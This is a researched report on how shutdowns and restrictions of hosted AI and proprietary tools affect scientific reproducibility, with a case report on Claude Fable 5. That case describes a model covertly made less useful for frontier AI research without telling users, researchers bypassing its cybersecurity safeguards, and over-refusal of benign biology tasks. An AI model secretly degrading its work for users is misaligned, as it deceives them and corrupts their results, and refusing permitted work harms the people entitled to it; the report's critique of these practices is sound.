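### The GPT-4 generation, 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI also gave six months' notice that it would shut down the last snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October, to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". The independent tracking site endoflife.date lists GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as having ended that day. However, the site compiles dates rather than testing the API, and OpenAI's shutdowns can run slightly late. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a member noted that a model due to close on 16 January 2026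 was still working four days later.

The same member compiled shutdown dates for each snapshot. The main ones in this generation are:

| Snapshots | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |

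Most of these snapshots lasted longer than critics had feared. In March 2023 OpenAI promised to maintain snapshots for only three months, and Kapoor and Narayanan called the prospects for reproducible research on the new models "dim-to-nonexistent". But OpenAI kept GPT-4's first snapshot running for three years.

Even so, the October shutdown affected far more papers than the loss of Codex. In biomedicine alone, Wolfrath and colleagues found 2,466 papers whose abstracts named GPT-4 and 1,256 whose abstracts named GPT-3.5 Turbo; some named both. On average, the GPT-4 papers appeared 660 days before the shutdown and the GPT-3.5 Turbo papers 708 days before it. Other teams therefore had nearly two years to rerun a typical paper's experiments, provided the paper named a snapshot that was still available. But 62% of the GPT-4 papers appeared less than two years before the shutdown.

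This time, OpenAI's emailed notice mentions no special access for researchers. Their only remaining option is dedicated capacity, which the company's sales team may arrange for some developers.

The shutdown also removed models that users had partly trained themselves. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples, such as a few thousand articles that people have already labelled. OpenAI keeps the resulting weights on its own servers. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 snapshot stayed available for two years after the snapshot itself was withdrawn, but OpenAI shut them down on 23 October 2026, along with all other fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A research team that had built a classifier this way lost it, but could use the same examples to fine-tune a newer model. The team would then have to test the new classifier, because it might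 label articles differently.

People who used the ChatGPT website had less time to prepare than API users. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, and leave the API unchanged. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after some paying subscribers asked for more time to move their work. User complaints had also delayed the withdrawal of Codex.

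After an owner withdraws a model, anyone who needs to study its behaviour has to find saved outputs. OpenAI withdrew the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. In October 2026, someone asked on the OpenAI Developer Forum for archived outputs and logs from that snapshot, and nobody had replied a month later.

### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Newspapers used Perspective to moderate readers' comments, and researchers used it to measure toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 to test the output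 of language models, and 29 to filter the text used to train them. Most of the others tested Perspective itself.

Perspective posed problems for reproducibility long before Jigsaw decided to close it. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time and let users call only the current version. It had a mailing list for changes but warned that it couldn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how this affected published results by rescoring old texts.

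The paper starts with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. In the published data, scored by September 2020, 21,744 openings scored above 0.5 and counted as toxic. When the same openings were scored again in February 2023, only 11,676 did. The paper describes this as a 49% fall, though these counts give 46%.

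The newer version was probably better. The older one scored a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87, presumably because of the club's name, and the newer one scored it at 0.01. The newer version also caught some obscene sentences that the older one had missed. But comparisons are still misleading if researchers mix scores from the two versions.

Such mixing had happened in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that compared 37 language models. HELM's team scored each model's output when they added the model, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs in April 2023. The main toxicity measure, the share of outputs counted as toxic, changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved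 the model from 35th place to 23rd.

That jump of 12 places was less dramatic than it looks. After the rescoring, only 1.8 percentage points separated the models in 17th and 34th place, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The least toxic models hardly moved. The old scores were therefore good enough to tell the best models from the worst, but not to rank those in the middle.

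The updates also affected research on making language models less toxic. The paper introducing one such method, UDDIA, had copied the scores of rival methods from an earlier paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA and its rivals with the same version of Perspective. They took the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each opening, then averaged these scores. UDDIA's average fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, months after its paper had been accepted for a leading conference. Its rivals' averages fell too, and UDDIA performed worse relative to them than it had in the published results.

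Pozzobon and colleagues could do all this only because other teams had published the texts their models produced and Perspective was still running. They advised researchers to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones, which will be impossible once Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February 2026, so researchers without access lost the chance to check earlier scores ten months before the shutdown.

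To preserve what they could of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it and released scores for 5.9 million texts. Anyone developing a replacement can score the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive can't provide scores for new texts or recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given.

Some of the affected findings were doubtful even while the service was running. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, in which its best F1 score was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the uncivil tweets and is usually right about those it flags. Perspective was therefore a poor tool for researchers measuring political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against concluding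 that it was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published more about its methods and biases than most companies do, which gave critics more to examine.

### What it costs to keep an old model

Running an old model takes computing capacity that its owner could use for newer ones. OpenAI cited its efforts to "optimize our compute capacity" in *GPT-4 API general availability*, the July 2023 post that set the closing date for text-davinci-003. The same post announced the end of 16 older embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. A single newer model already handled 99.9% of embedding requests.

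A little-used model is expensive because it has to be ready when a request arrives. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. An owner that wants instant answers has to set aside at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even if the model gets only ten requests a day. Storing the weights on a disk costs very little, so an owner can promise to preserve a model without promising to let anyone use it.

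Owners can also reduce what a withdrawal costs users. The lists of numbers that different embedding models produce aren't comparable, so anyone who switched models had to process all their text again, and OpenAI offered to pay for that. It made no similar offer to researchers who would have to repeat a study.

Jigsaw said it was closing Perspective because AI had moved on, there was less demand for a separate toxicity tool and its own mission was changing. It did not give capacity as the reason. An owner that has lost interest in a service can hand it to someone else, as Meta did in 2022 with Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that went to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and the instructions given to the people who labelled its training data, or to find the project a new home. They argue that a release would cost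 very little, but accept that Jigsaw may not own everything it would need to publish. In its closing notice, Jigsaw mentions neither a release nor a transfer, and says it will not directly help users move to another tool.

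## Case report: Claude Fable 5 and restrictions on researchers in 2026

A provider can also restrict what researchers do with a model it still offers, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government order led the company to switch the model off for everyone for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released two versions of a model with the same weights. Mythos 5 went only to a few vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that check requests for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, states that flagged requests in the Claude app went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user.

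### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. When users asked for help building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the users. The company has since replaced the system card passage describing this practice, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. It gives three examples of methods for making answers less useful: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal states while it runs, and fine-tuning a small number of weights.

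Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is a tiny share of all requests, but it could be a large share of an affected laboratory's. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and used Claude as much as the average one, the limits would have touched

0.03 / 0.1 = 30%

of their requests. If they were ten times heavier users, the figure would be 3%.

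Anthropic said it imposed the restrictions for safety reasons. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later statement in which the company explained the secrecy. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and so allowed an earlier release.

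Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would widen the gap between them. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about the effect on people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. None of them cited an experiment that the limits had spoiled, and the model had been out for only a day.

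Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why the company had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology. Without one, he could not trust the model in his own field. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card posted on the forum LessWrong, also defends the restriction as legitimate but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

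Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the limits visible. The next day it announced that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, starting that week, and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. It also warned of more false alarms. These changes addressed the complaint about honesty but not Howard's complaint about the balance of power, because the restriction remained. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

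Pinning the model version or saving the model name with each response would not have helped against the hidden limits, because the weakened answers came from Fable 5 itself. Because Anthropic had published the policy, researchers in the affected fields also had reason to suspect that any poor answer had been weakened, even if it was an ordinary mistake.

### The June shutdown

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.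 Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. It argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had the most to lose from the order, but it named the models it had tested, and most of them were available to others.

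The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models, sharing information about misuse and providing computing power for government research, but did not say which of these commitments the government had required. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, starting with a set of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June.

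The evaluation company Mercor tested Fable 5 in June and again after the shutdown, and found that it performed worse on some tasks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on software engineering tasks fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults in running software, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on professional-services tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The results are consistent with that explanation, since a general decline in the model would probably have lowered both scores, but a count of rerouted tasks would be stronger evidence.

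OpenAI faced a similar limit that month, but before its model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, 26 June, when it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies' participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

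Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after what Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) calls a green light from the government. Most researchers therefore got the model about two weeks late, but none of them lost a model they were already using.

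The order against Anthropic was written in terms of nationality, which matters for laboratories with international staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Providers with such controls could obey a future order without shutting off access for everyone. An American professor might then keep access to a model that a foreign doctoral student in the same group had lost.

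### Biology requests

Biologists faced a much broader restriction than AI researchers did, but theirs was visible. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company accepted that the block would frustrate biologists in the meantime.

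Some of the evidence for the risk came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could make up for missing expertise. With only six pairs, however, the ranking could easily have depended partly on who participated, and no group worked without the model for comparison.

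Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the company's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore imposed the restriction as a precaution, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the restriction was proportionate.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% as the reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

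At first, the replacement may have been no worse. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 52.6%. The test covers science in general, and the Fable scores include the effects of its safeguards, so the results don't measure what biologists lost. But they suggest that being sent to Opus 5 became a greater disadvantage in September.

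Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program alongside Fable 5.1. The programme, which it developed with the US government, lets vetted professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. At launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants and planned to open enrolment more widely. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it discussed access for others with the government. According to a separate Anthropic announcement, the programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards more permissive of biology. Scientists outside the programme can still use Opus. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions worldwide, but notes that biology and chemistry researchers will "still be limited to our Opus-class models" for now.

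LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many benign tasks. Its paper *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on several tests, most refusals came after the model had begun the analysis, typically after it had run four commands. A researcher who turns on fallback can finish the analysis, but only with a second model's help.

### What a benchmark score measures

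Fallbacks also make it hard to say how good Fable 5 is. The clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The evaluation company Vals AI ran the test through the API and let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, also gives the score Vals AI obtained when it counted refusals as errors.

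| What was tested | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the public version's safeguards (Anthropic's own test) | 94.1% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused | 93.18% |
| Fable 5, with every refusal counted as an error | 55.56% |

The 93.18% figure measures a service made of two models. It is the right figure for someone who has turned on fallback and doesn't mind which model answers. The 55.56% figure is the share of questions that the public could get Fable 5 itself to answer correctly. It depends on both the model's knowledge and how readily the classifier intervenes, so it is a poor measure of either.

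If both scores come from the same answers, they also limit what the refusal rate could have been. The gap of 37.62 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. It can't have refused more than 44.44%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between

55.56 / (100 − 37.62) ≈ 89%

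and

55.56 / (100 − 44.44) = 100%

Fable 5 did well on the questions it answered, but Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers counted in the 93.18% score. The 89–100% range cannot be compared directly with other models' scores on the full test, because the classifier did not remove questions at random. Only the Mythos 5 score measures the underlying model on all 198 questions, and outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's report of that score.

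Broad averages can hide the effect of refusals. Counting refusals as errors lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but dropped it from 2nd place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The effect persisted in the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that weaker models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks when the company ran SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures.

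Other evaluators made different choices. Artificial Analysis published one blended score, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those with a fallback to Opus 4.8. This required searching separate event logs, because the answers did not show the switch. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation would not share its private questions on those terms.

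*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. The GPQA calculation shows that this is slightly too strong, since an evaluator who publishes both scores gives readers a useful range. The article's description of scores with the classifiers on as a moving target is more accurate, as Mercor's results showed a few weeks later.

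### Three effects on the same study

Suppose a team puts 1,000 questions about AI engineering to Fable 5, which would normally answer 80% correctly, and a classifier flags 100 of the questions.

With hidden limits, accuracy on the flagged questions might fall to 40%. The team would count 720 + 40 = 760 correct answers and report 76%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. That range excludes the true 80%, and the team could not detect the mistake from its data. An accidental server fault could cause the same hidden error, but it is less likely to affect only one research topic.

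With visible limits, the team knows which 100 answers are missing or came from another model. It can report 80% on the other 900 and say what kind of question it had to leave out, so the result is narrower but sound. Visible limits are little help, though, to a biologist whose whole project falls in the blocked area. Scientists probably lost more working time to the openly announced biology restriction than to the hidden one, which affected few requests and lasted only days.

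Losing all access stops the study, but the team keeps the answers it has already collected. If the shutdown came after 600 questions in random order, the team could still report about 80%, with a margin of error of 3.2 points instead of 2.5. Nobody could have reproduced the work between 12 June and 1 July. The team could have asked the remaining 400 questions in July, but the new classifier was in place by then, so the team would have had to check whether the two batches differed before combining them.

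## Historical comparison: earlier proprietary software, instruments and data services

Scientists relied on programs, instruments and data that companies controlled long before language models existed. These earlier cases partly support two opposing views of hosted AI. One is that it is nothing new, because scientists have always worked with closed tools. The other is that it is different in kind, because an installed program usually keeps running, while a hosted model can change or disappear for all its users at once.

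### Gaussian and its competitors

The program Gaussian calculates the properties of molecules from the equations of quantum mechanics. John Pople's group at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version in the 1970s and gave it away. *The business of quantum chemistry* (Krieger, 2013) reports that users altered the program, sometimes broke it and complained to the developers, who copyrighted it in the early 1980s and formed a company in 1987. The company's president, Michael Frisch, argued that people who write free software tend to neglect dull work such as quality testing. Sales paid for that work and for new methods that research grants did not cover.

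The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *GAUSSIAN Usage Agreement* passed the licence's restrictions on to the centre's users. They could not use Gaussian in any way that helped a competitor, and they needed the company's written approval to publish running times or any other performance figures. The company could refuse "for any reason whatsoever". Anthropic's terms for Claude similarly ban using it to build competing models.

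Some chemists could not use Gaussian. Reinhart Ahlrichs of Karlsruhe University, whose group had developed the rival program Turbomole, told Chemistry World that the company behind it had a long blacklist that included him (*Gaussian; AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline; parallel trading of pharmaceuticals*). This made it very difficult to referee papers with Gaussian results, which he found "intolerable".

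In *Comments on the “Banned by Gaussian” Website*, Frisch replied that the company excluded only competitors' research groups, not whole universities. Of the 11 universities critics had listed, ten were using the latest version and the other had not returned the licence it was offered. Frisch also argued that nobody needed Gaussian to reproduce a Gaussian result, because the company published all its methods and other packages could run almost every calculation, if less conveniently. He put the exceptions at no more than a few per cent of published calculations.

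Frisch had a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is a good argument. Any chemist who knows the equations can write a second program to solve them, and if the two programs agree, readers have evidence that does not depend on either supplier. But his reply does not address the ban on publishing performance figures, which made it harder for chemists to learn which program was better.

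Customers who already had a copy were fairly safe. Ten of the 11 universities had the older Gaussian 98, so at least nine had both it and the new version. The University of Cambridge's *Gaussian 03* lists that version as installed on most of the chemistry department's local computing servers, and a new release does not alter a locally installed copy.

### MATLAB at Harbin

MATLAB, made by the US company MathWorks, is a programming language and software package that engineers and scientists use for calculations and simulations. On 5 June 2020, the US government added Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), both had sought US goods for Chinese military programmes, and the institute had tried to use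 US technology for missiles. Exporters now needed a licence to supply either university with any item covered by US export rules, and officials would normally refuse one.

MathWorks told users at both universities that it was "prohibited from providing technical or customer support", according to an email quoted in CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020). Lew and Xue report in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that the institute learned of the ban that weekend and did not know how many people it would affect. Students told reporters that classes would suffer little, partly because free programs could do similar work.

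The effect on research is harder to establish. One student told Chinese media that researchers could no longer publish papers using MATLAB. In *US move a disservice to academics*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, Yang (2020) wrote that the ban also covered graphs and data produced with the software. The US rule restricts exports, re-exports and transfers but does not mention publications. Researchers may have feared that a paper naming MATLAB would reveal unlicensed use.

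The restrictions could also be evaded. Beihang University in Beijing had been on the Entity List since 2001, but Lew's *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls* used tender documents to show that the university had obtained MATLAB through other companies.

Two mathematicians at Peking University responded to the Harbin ban by developing a Chinese alternative to MATLAB, Beitai Tianyuan. Peking University's *From “Firecracker” to Breakthrough* (2025) reports that they had a prototype within six months and that more than 300 universities had adopted the program by 2024. The university has an interest in the program's success, and the adoption figure does not show how many researchers stopped using MATLAB. Universities that switch are less exposed to US sanctions, but their new supplier's core code is also closed, so they cannot inspect it.

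An installed copy of MATLAB may still depend on MathWorks. SciVision's *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025) says that for about five years MATLAB had, by default, effectively required the company's licence servers. On 18 May 2025, a ransomware attack took down many of the company's online services. MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025) records that the browser version returned after five days, but the service for managing licences did not fully recover until 5 June. CybersecAsia reports that organisations with their own licence servers were less affected. Some students reportedly got installed copies to start by first disconnecting their computers from the internet.

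MATLAB kept working elsewhere after the Harbin ban, but the 2026 export directive on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide.

### Statistical packages and spreadsheets

Most users of commercial statistics programs cannot read the code, but they can test a program on problems whose answers they already know. The economist Bruce McCullough tested several popular packages this way. In *Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software* (1999), he found weaknesses in the random number generators of SAS, SPSS and S-Plus, and in some of their standard statistical routines. Another commercial program, SHAZAM, also failed some of his tests, and its maker published a list of the improvements it made in response.

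Microsoft was slower to fix Excel. When McCullough and Heiser (2008) published *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2007*, some of Excel's errors had been public since 1994. The paper describes a problem in which Excel's Solver tool had to fit a curve to 14 data points. The correct value for one of the curve's two parameters was 238.94, but Solver stopped at 454.12 and displayed a message that it had converged on a solution. Even with its settings adjusted for better accuracy, Solver got no digits right on 11 of 27 such problems.

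The open-source spreadsheet Gnumeric copied Excel so closely that it reproduced many of Excel's errors. Its few part-time programmers fixed them within months of learning about them. Open code may have helped, but the maker of SHAZAM, a commercial product, also fixed errors, so Microsoft's priorities probably mattered more than the secrecy of its code.

Outsiders could make a strong case against Excel because they had the correct answers to the test problems and a copy of the program that didn't change. Anyone with Excel 2007 can still repeat the tests and get the same wrong answers.

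Hosted spreadsheets removed that second advantage. In *Spreadsheets in the Cloud*, McCullough and Yalta (2013) tested Google Spreadsheet, Microsoft's Excel Web App and Zoho Sheet in May 2011. In one test, they calculated the standard deviation of the nine whole numbers from 99,999,991 to 99,999,999. These have the same spacing as the numbers 1 to 9 and so the same standard deviation, about 2.74, but Google Spreadsheet gave 2.31.

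A well-known shortcut produces errors of this kind. It calculates the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, as

(Σx² − (Σx)² / n) / (n − 1)

For these nine numbers, both terms in the outer brackets are close to 9 × 10^16, and they differ by only 60. Computers usually store such numbers in a 64-bit format, which at that size can represent only every 16th whole number, so rounding errors overwhelm the difference. McCullough and Yalta could not find out which method Google used.

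McCullough and Yalta repeated their tests of online spreadsheets in March 2012. Four of the 66 entries in their results had changed, two for the better and two for the worse. Excel Web App could now draw graphs and had corrected a probability, but it returned tiny non-zero values in a regression where the exact answer was zero. Zoho Sheet could no longer draw a graph that it had drawn correctly before. None of these changes would have mattered to many scientists. The more serious problem was that the spreadsheets had no version numbers and nobody could go back to the 2011 versions. McCullough and Yalta concluded that the programs were unsuitable for any work that needed checking.

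### Gene chips

A gene chip, or microarray, measures the activity of thousands of genes at once using short pieces of DNA, called probes, attached to its surface. Genetic material from a sample sticks to the probes it matches, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active the corresponding gene is. To interpret the results, a researcher has to know which gene each probe matches.

Microarray manufacturers did not always provide enough information to check which gene a probe measured. *Comparison of gene coverage of mouse oligonucleotide microarray platforms* (2006) reports that, for proprietary reasons, vendors very often gave only an identifier for a representative sequence, which was not necessarily the sequence they had used to design the probe. If the identifier pointed to the wrong gene, a scientist could measure one gene accurately and publish the result under another gene's name.

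When probe sequences were available, outsiders could test the labels. In *Alternative mapping of probes to genes for Affymetrix chips* (2004), Gautier, Møller and colleagues compared the probes on a widely used human chip with a public database of gene sequences. The manufacturer's grouping of probes was consistent with the database in 36% of cases. Not every discrepancy was a mistake when the company designed the chip, because knowledge of the human genome was still changing. *Re-Annotator* (2015) found incomplete or incorrect labels for a quarter of the probes on three Illumina chips.

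The labels could also change after a study was finished. Perez-Iratxeta and Andrade (2005), in *Inconsistencies over time in 5% of NetAffx probe-to-gene annotations*, found that about 5% of the probe sets on one Affymetrix chip changed their associated genes over two years of updates. Identical readings from the same chip might therefore produce different lists of active genes in 2003 and 2005. They advised researchers to publish probe-set identifiers as well as gene names, so that readers could apply the latest labels. This advice resembles asking authors to name a model snapshot instead of an alias, except that the old chip readings remain usable.

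Researchers also worried that chips from different makers gave different results. *Reproducibility of microarray data* reports that some earlier comparisons found similar results across laboratories and chips, while others found little overlap in the genes that appeared to change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led a large test, the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, which began in 2005. According to *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*, more than 130 scientists from 51 organisations took part, using six commercial chip systems and one developed at a research institution.

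The project measured the same four samples on every system, generally with five repeats at each of three sites. That comes to about

7 systems × 3 sites × 4 samples × 5 repeats = 420 chips

Two of the samples were mixtures of the other two, so the researchers could calculate roughly what the readings for the mixtures should be. If a gene's level is *a* in the first sample and *b* in the second, a mixture of three parts of the first to one of the second should contain roughly 0.75*a* + 0.25*b*. If a chip's reading is very different, the chip is measuring badly, and researchers can detect this without access to the information its maker keeps secret.

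The MAQC results were reassuring. *Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* summarises them as showing relatively low variation within and between sites, with high agreement between systems on thousands of genes. It also notes that MAQC measured technical variation and did not try to answer a biological question. Reference samples that differ strongly are probably easier to tell apart than groups of patients with slightly different forms of a disease.

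Agreement between microarray systems also depended on disclosure of probe sequences. One study in *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* compared five systems and found that their results agreed better when researchers matched probes by sequence instead of by other identifiers. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* reports that the MAQC project's data are public and that some of its biological samples are on sale, so a laboratory can compare a new instrument's results with the old ones.

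### Proprietary file formats

Many microscopes and mass spectrometers save data in formats that only the manufacturer fully documents. A laboratory may own an instrument and its data but still need the manufacturer's software to read the data. If the manufacturer stops supporting an old format, files saved in it may become unreadable.

Researchers responded by writing converters. The Open Microscopy Environment, an academic collaboration, developed Bio-Formats, a free software library that reads more than 150 image formats, some of which its developers had to work out from example files. For mass spectrometry, the free ProteoWizard software converts manufacturers' files to an open format called mzML, partly by using code libraries that the manufacturers allow it to distribute. These libraries make the data readable without revealing the manufacturers' formats, but ProteoWizard needs the manufacturers'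 cooperation to support new instruments this way.

A laboratory has to convert each file only once, and the converted copy does not depend on the manufacturer, although it may lack details that the converter could not read.

### Google Flu Trends and Twitter data

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many people in the United States were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google launched it in 2008 but never published the full list of search terms behind the estimates. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues reported that the service had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They compared its estimates with official figures from doctors' reports, which arrived later but did not depend on Google.

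Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine were part of the cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have led healthy or mildly ill people to make more flu-related searches. If an update raises these searches by 20% while illness stays the same, a model trained on the old pattern will overestimate the amount of flu.

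"The Parable of Google Flu" (2014) suggested that changes to Google's search engine had contributed to errors in Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches. Outside researchers could not prove this, because they had neither the search terms nor the old search engine. The paper also attributed errors to the way Google's engineers had selected the terms. They had compared 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match past flu seasons by chance. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015 but left the old ones available.

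Twitter withdrew its data more abruptly. From 2021 the company had let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. On 2 February 2023 it announced that free access to its API would end within a week. The change was delayed, but the paid plans that most academics could afford offered far less data, and large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

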